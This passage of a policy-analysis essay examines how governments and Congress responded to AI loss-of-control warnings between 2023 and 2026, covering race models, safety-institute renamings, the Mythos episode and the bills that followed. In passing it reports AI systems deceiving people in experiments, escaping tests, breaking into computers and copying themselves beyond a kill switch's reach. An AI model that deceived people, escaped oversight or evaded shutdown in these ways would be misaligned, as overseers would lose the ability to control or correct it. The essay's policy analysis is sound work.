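holding back = q × (c × L + (1 − c) × R)

building first = h × L

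Here q is the chance that a rival builds the technology if the government holds back, and c is the chance that the rival then loses control of it. L is the loss if anyone loses control, and R is the loss if the rival keeps control and dominates the world. Finally, h is the chance that the government loses control if it hurries to be first.

In this example, q is 60%, c is 10% and h is 20%. If losing control is twice as bad as being dominated, the expected loss is 0.66R from holding back and 0.4R from building first, so the government builds, even though hurrying makes it twice as likely as its rival to lose control. If losing control is twenty times as bad, the expected loss is 1.74R from holding back and 4R from building, so the government holds back. It switches from building to holding back when losing control is about four times as bad as being dominated. A warning is therefore most likely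 to backfire with officials who are impressed by AI's power but see loss of control as a manageable accident.

The decision also depends on the rival. If losing control is only twice as bad, lowering q from 60% to 30% would be enough to make the government hold back. Good intelligence about the rival, or a treaty that each side can verify, might therefore influence the decision more than another warning. The calculation leaves out the rival's reaction, which could make racing worse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

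The standard historical example is the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who largely wrote it, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter told President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked for a link between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium, and faster experiments. Roosevelt saw it in October and set up a committee, which began by providing $6,000 for materials.

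The letter clearly led to the committee, since Roosevelt wrote back to tell Einstein about it, but its connection to the bomb is much weaker. The committee moved slowly, and the United States committed to a large programme only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready during the war. The British work had begun with the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham, who made their own calculations. The Americans might well have built the bomb without Einstein's letter, perhaps somewhat later.

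It is also debatable whether the warning backfired. Szilard specifically feared a German bomb, and he wanted the Americans to work on one of their own. The episode is a better lesson about q. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies didn't find this out until late 1944, and by then the American project had its own momentum. Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but hardly anyone else did. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

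Secrecy can alarm a rival too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin also had reports from spies, so Flyorov's letter was not the only reason for the programme that followed.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The government would give AI and data-centre companies multiyear funding and contracts, and give AI top priority for defence supplies. The commission offered little public evidence that China had such a programme.

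Warnings may have helped persuade the commissioners that AGI would decide the balance of power. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a widely read series of essays in which he warned about loss of control and China, and predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But the commission's job is to worry about China, and company heads who promise enormous benefits also say that AI will be enormously powerful. We can't tell from the order of events which of these mattered.

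Causation is easier to show for a company. In May 2015, three months after publicly warning about superhuman AI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and the two helped found OpenAI that December. Altman surely had other motives, but in the email he gave the danger and the race as his reasons.

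People who don't accept the warnings also describe AI as a race. When Trump announced in September 2026 that he would rename AI "superintelligence", he backed industry self-regulation and promised to keep America's lead over China (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)).

### Which frames reach Congress

Researchers have studied three broad frames in American AI policy: economic (jobs and growth), geopolitical (rivalry and security) and ethical (rights and fairness). In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about five million of the public's Twitter messages about AI with messages on the subject from the Congresses of 2017 to 2021. Using statistical models of which came first, Schiff found that the public's interest in AI led Congress's, but only when people discussed the economy. More public talk about ethics was not followed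 by more in Congress.

A change that comes first isn't necessarily the cause, because the same news story may reach the public before it reaches a senator's press office. The data also end before ChatGPT's release. The result still complements Schiff and Schiff's experiment, in which state legislators' offices responded equally well to ethical and economic emails. Offices may read an ethical argument that someone sends them without adopting one from the public.

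State officials also tend to stress the benefits of AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they usually discussed briefly and vaguely. Someone who warns state officials about loss of control is therefore competing with a favourable view of AI as well as with other worries.

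### How AI bills become partisan

State AI bills often passed with support from both parties before 2023. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed four sets of debates that ended in laws (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). In the survey, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

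Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, but some legislators denied that there was any bias to remove. Its Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that people should be able to see inside the "black box". The legislature dropped the bias requirement and passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, also supported the bill.

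In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans opposed an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race, although it included no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics testified in its favour.

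Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a bill is most likely to win support from both parties when its supporters present AI as a new problem and keep it separate from issues that already divide the parties. They call the search for a more favorable policy area "subsystem shopping", as when Colorado's bill combined policing with schools. They also suspect that some of the agreement was shallow, since a Republican may accept a disclosure rule to head off something stricter while a Democrat accepts it as a first step.

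We should be careful with these results because only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, the four cases exclude bills that failed, and none of the bills was about loss of control. Colorado's facial recognition bill also restricted the government rather than private business, which may have mattered more to Republicans than the academics did. But the pattern suggests that efforts to prevent loss of control could win support from both parties because it is a new problem that neither party has claimed, as Cantwell and Rounds's letter shows. Agreement between the parties may end once someone proposes a licensing agency.

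### Safety or innovation

Politicians who favour the race frame may assume that voters want innovation first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this assumption in December 2025 on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

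People chose regulations that put safety first roughly 56% of the time, and ones that put innovation first roughly 44%. This gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was weaker and could have been chance (P = 0.072). Left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences, but well-educated, high-earning managers and professionals cared less about safety than others did. Officials and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much voters want safety.

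The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not loss of control. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing safety, and nobody told them that a rival might get ahead. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that public opinion in the two leading AI countries will produce a treaty.

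### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, so we can see what changed along with the names. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes his assurance that the institute's work "won't change". It also says that the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announces a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. eWeek points out that the institute's original task in 2023 was to explore all the risks, including social harms.

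The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interprets the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI, and warns that such systems carry serious risks of their own.

Britain kept loss of control on its list of AI risks. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Bias was no longer part of the institute's work, though Kyle said other parts of his department would handle it.

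The American change went further. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It doesn't mention loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The center also had to assess rival countries' AI, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of international standards, all tasks that fit a view of AI as a race between countries.

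Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was continuing under a new name, and the center did stay within the same standards agency. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation", and thought Lutnick somewhat contradicted himself by promising both national security standards and freedom from them.

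By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reports that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring it more money, while others feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

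The new names probably didn't cause these changes. Trump had already revoked Biden's order before the American institute was first renamed, and ministers choose a name to suit a policy they have mostly decided on. A name can still affect what happens later, because staff, job applicants and budget officials use it to judge what work belongs at the institute. The British institute kept studying loss of control after dropping "safety" from its name, so that research didn't depend on the word.

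Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" may cause more practical trouble. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the new term as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" by November, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Campaigners such as ControlAI use the same word for the future systems they want governments to prohibit. An official who reads their proposal with the government's definition in mind could think they want to ban ordinary AI software, such as a program that sorts the department's post.

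## How governments answered the warnings of 2023 to 2026

Officials can answer a warning about AI with a speech, an institution or a binding rule. A speech takes almost no staff or money, and the speaker can drop the subject the next day. An institution, such as a testing office or a committee, needs both, but it usually can't make a company do anything. A binding rule can force companies to act, and it can come from a legislature or from an official who already has the power to give orders. Since 2023, governments have talked about extinction without restricting anyone, and have also restricted companies while their leaders said there was nothing to fear.

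### Speeches, institutes and two California bills

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. In the same speech, she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models, so she evidently didn't see the danger as a reason to build less AI.

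The EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. But the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so the extinction warnings can't have started it. Negotiators added the duties for the most capable models late, after both ChatGPT's release and the warnings of 2023, and it is hard to say which of the two had more influence.

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, that he didn't want to be alarmist and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration doesn't mention extinction and isn't binding.

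The institutions created around the Bletchley summit mattered more than its declaration. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the summit, and the participants commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The extinction warnings don't fully explain these institutions, since Britain had promised £100 million in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, for the taskforce that became its institute.

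Binding law took longer and came from a state government. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't let the state stop them from releasing a model.

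American leaders changed their tone between the two bills. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and mocked "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. What national leaders say about AI is a poor guide to what a state will enact. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill while President Biden's order on AI was still in force, and signed the weaker one when the White House openly scorned AI safety.

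### Mythos

The next big alarm in Washington came in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials could find this worrying without accepting a forecast about future systems. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes days of round-the-clock calls among senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise the banking system.

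Their first attempt at a response failed in May, when David Sacks persuaded President Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review. This angered Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who later got Trump to sign a weaker version. This version asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

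Companies could refuse the 30-day review, and officials gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, reports that the earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted only 14. The order also gave agencies 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set up a centre under the Treasury to coordinate the repair of software flaws. 王's article comes from China's military press, so it is more reliable on the order's terms than on American motives.

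A compulsory measure followed within two weeks, when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) reports that the administration then cleared more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5.

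By mid-July, officials were reportedly choosing who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called this arrangement voluntary, but the people who described it to CNBC disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

The administration did not handle this smoothly. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, found that technology chiefs at federal agencies had no clear instructions on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, describes mounting criticism of those restrictions. Still, the administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, and within months it was controlling access to their best products.

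### Congress in September 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September. By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). That was a lot for three days, though Congress has 535 voting members. Most of those who called for action were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*).

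Others found the warnings off-putting. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who come with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. This is one person's view, and more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", but it shows that the risk Nate Soares's critics worry about is real with some listeners. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because it could learn the subject on behalf of everyone else's staff.

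Coxon's post described a danger but didn't endorse a particular bill, so members promoted whichever bill they preferred.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
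| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (the FRONTIER Act) | Make large developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senator John Kennedy | Require a kill switch that companies control |

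Several of these bills were older than the warnings. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, introduced theirs in 2025. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policies are often ready before a problem and a political opening come along. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Their bill therefore proposed a fairly small change, at least compared with a ban.

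A kill switch is easier to explain than a testing programme, and Kennedy thought his kill switch proposal was the only idea that could pass quickly. The switch would help with a model running on its developer's own computers, but much less once the model had copied itself elsewhere, which is one outcome that people who fear loss of control expect.

Sanders and Casar proposed by far the biggest change, a bill to ban superintelligence. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of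 mass destruction.

A strict reading of that last ban might prohibit some existing models, because they have deceived people in experiments, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Others objected to stopping American companies before China had agreed to stop its own. The bill would require work towards an international ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

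Congressional leaders did not share the urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. The House had only four working days left before the midterm congressional elections in November. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, Majority Leader John Thune was still working on a bill he hadn't published. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September. Kennedy said that passing an AI law before the midterms "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

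### Trump and the Pentagon

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered. He believed AI was powerful but did not see a danger of losing control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump was instead worried about losing to China, and that he put America's lead at about a year.

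Four days later Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in a post that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He apparently saw this as a reason to doubt the warnings, although asking for something that could hurt you is usually a sign of sincerity. He may have suspected that the companies didn't expect strict rules.

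The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was equally dismissive. He told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and that Coxon's post had gathered fears about data centres, lost jobs and change into "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the dangers. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also describes his part in a long dispute with Anthropic, which had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon had declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute gave Michael a reason to dismiss a warning associated with Anthropic, whether or not it was sound.

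Public statements like these also don't show everything an administration does. Raw Story describes Wiles, Bessent and others meeting almost daily to discuss AI's risks and possible safeguards, even as Trump dismissed calls for regulation. The administration did respond within three weeks, on the industry's preferred terms. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance presented them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

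### Europe and the United Nations

European leaders were much more willing to agree with the warnings. Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called within days for global rules against AI's risks. On 16 September von der Leyen called for "pacing" the most advanced models, the word AI company employees had used in their July statement. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries.

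On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, signed a more detailed joint statement. They called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts, and for shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and call governments together when AI's abilities crossed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the German chancellor and the Canadian prime minister among the signatories. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India.

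In October Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This is consistent with wanting global rules, since a model could escape from a laboratory in a country with no such law. The AI Act's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should manage. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it might not have prevented a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

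Later promises were weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France signed this but not September's call for mandatory tests. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

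Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The deadline makes it easier to hold governments to account, but he can't compel them to meet it.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate and will take over in January 2027. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country. He wants a pause and a ban, so he has reason to read the results that way, and even if AI came up often, it may not be why Democrats won. The change of control matters for AI bills either way. In September, several Democrats were already describing AI as something to take up in 2027.

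Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus to focus on advanced AI's safety and security risks. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that can recruit supporters and agree on wording but can't formally approve a bill. Whitesides wants to avoid a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, so the caucus seems unlikely to adopt the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed.

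Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. She also favours a pause in advanced AI. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed to impose one across the industry. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will do much, because technology companies fund politicians' campaigns and help write the laws that govern their own industry.

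By early December Congress had enacted none of the five bills in the table. The only American laws on the most capable models were still the three state laws, all enacted before Coxon resigned. The September warnings had led to many speeches, an executive order, several international statements and the beginnings of some new institutions.

Three months is a short time for Congress, however. In Slotkin's own example, President Truman signed the law that created the atomic energy committee almost exactly a year after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Legislators needed a year even after so dramatic a demonstration of a new technology, so an empty record after one autumn is weak evidence about whether the AI warnings will eventually lead to a law.

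### Do demonstrations move officials more than forecasts?

The same president faced both Mythos and the September warnings, which allows a rough comparison. His administration imposed compulsory controls within months after Mythos's abilities were demonstrated, but when researchers forecast extinction, he called the idea a hoax and chose cooperation with the industry. This fits the view that officials respond more to what a system has done than to what people expect a later one to do. Officials also don't need to judge p(doom) to act on a demonstration, because a flaw in a bank's software can be confirmed.

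But the two cases differ in many other ways, including the kind of danger. Mythos raised the prospect of criminals or foreign governments attacking banks and power grids, which security agencies already exist to prevent, while no agency is dedicated to preventing extinction by AI. In the Mythos case, export controls were also available, and the Treasury had an obvious interest.

The Hugging Face break-in helps distinguish between these explanations because it demonstrated the problem Coxon feared. It reportedly deepened officials' concern, yet the voluntary testing framework that followed dealt with hacking ability. If demonstrations were enough by themselves, we would have expected a stronger response to loss of control. Officials may act fastest when a demonstration also involves an enemy they already have and a threat they can address with existing powers.

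The warnings also reached different people. A president can impose export controls under existing powers, whereas Congress has to pass a bill, and it was about to recess for an election. The reaction to Mythos may have had other causes. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have made officials more willing to restrict Anthropic's models in June, though they soon became involved in access to OpenAI's models too. 王 attributes the June order partly to public unease, citing polls in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

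The September response doesn't show the effect of forecasts alone either. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. The 21 countries' statement cited both the warnings from scientists and executives and AI systems that had escaped tests and broken into real computers. Coxon may have drawn attention to evidence that was already persuading people.

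Later events make it even harder to isolate his effect. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Those attacks would have worried officials even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The midterms gave Democrats a reason to attack Republicans for doing nothing. Jobs and data centres mattered too. In the week after Coxon's post, the only AI-related bill Johnson planned to bring to the House floor was about data centres.

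Forecasts can also lead governments to prepare before a demonstration happens. The American centre that was testing models in 2026 began as the safety institute announced around the Bletchley summit, when the danger was mostly a prediction. To react quickly to a demonstration, officials need people who can already interpret it, which means paying them while the danger still looks speculative.

Human extinction can't be demonstrated in time for a government to learn from it, so officials have to decide which smaller failures would justify stronger measures. The 21 countries' proposal for agreed thresholds would combine forecasts with demonstrations. Experts would say in advance which AI abilities or incidents should worry governments, and governments would meet when one of them appeared. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted something similar for swine flu, with vaccine stored in advance and a trigger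 for using it. So far, the two countries with most of the leading AI developers have not endorsed the proposal.
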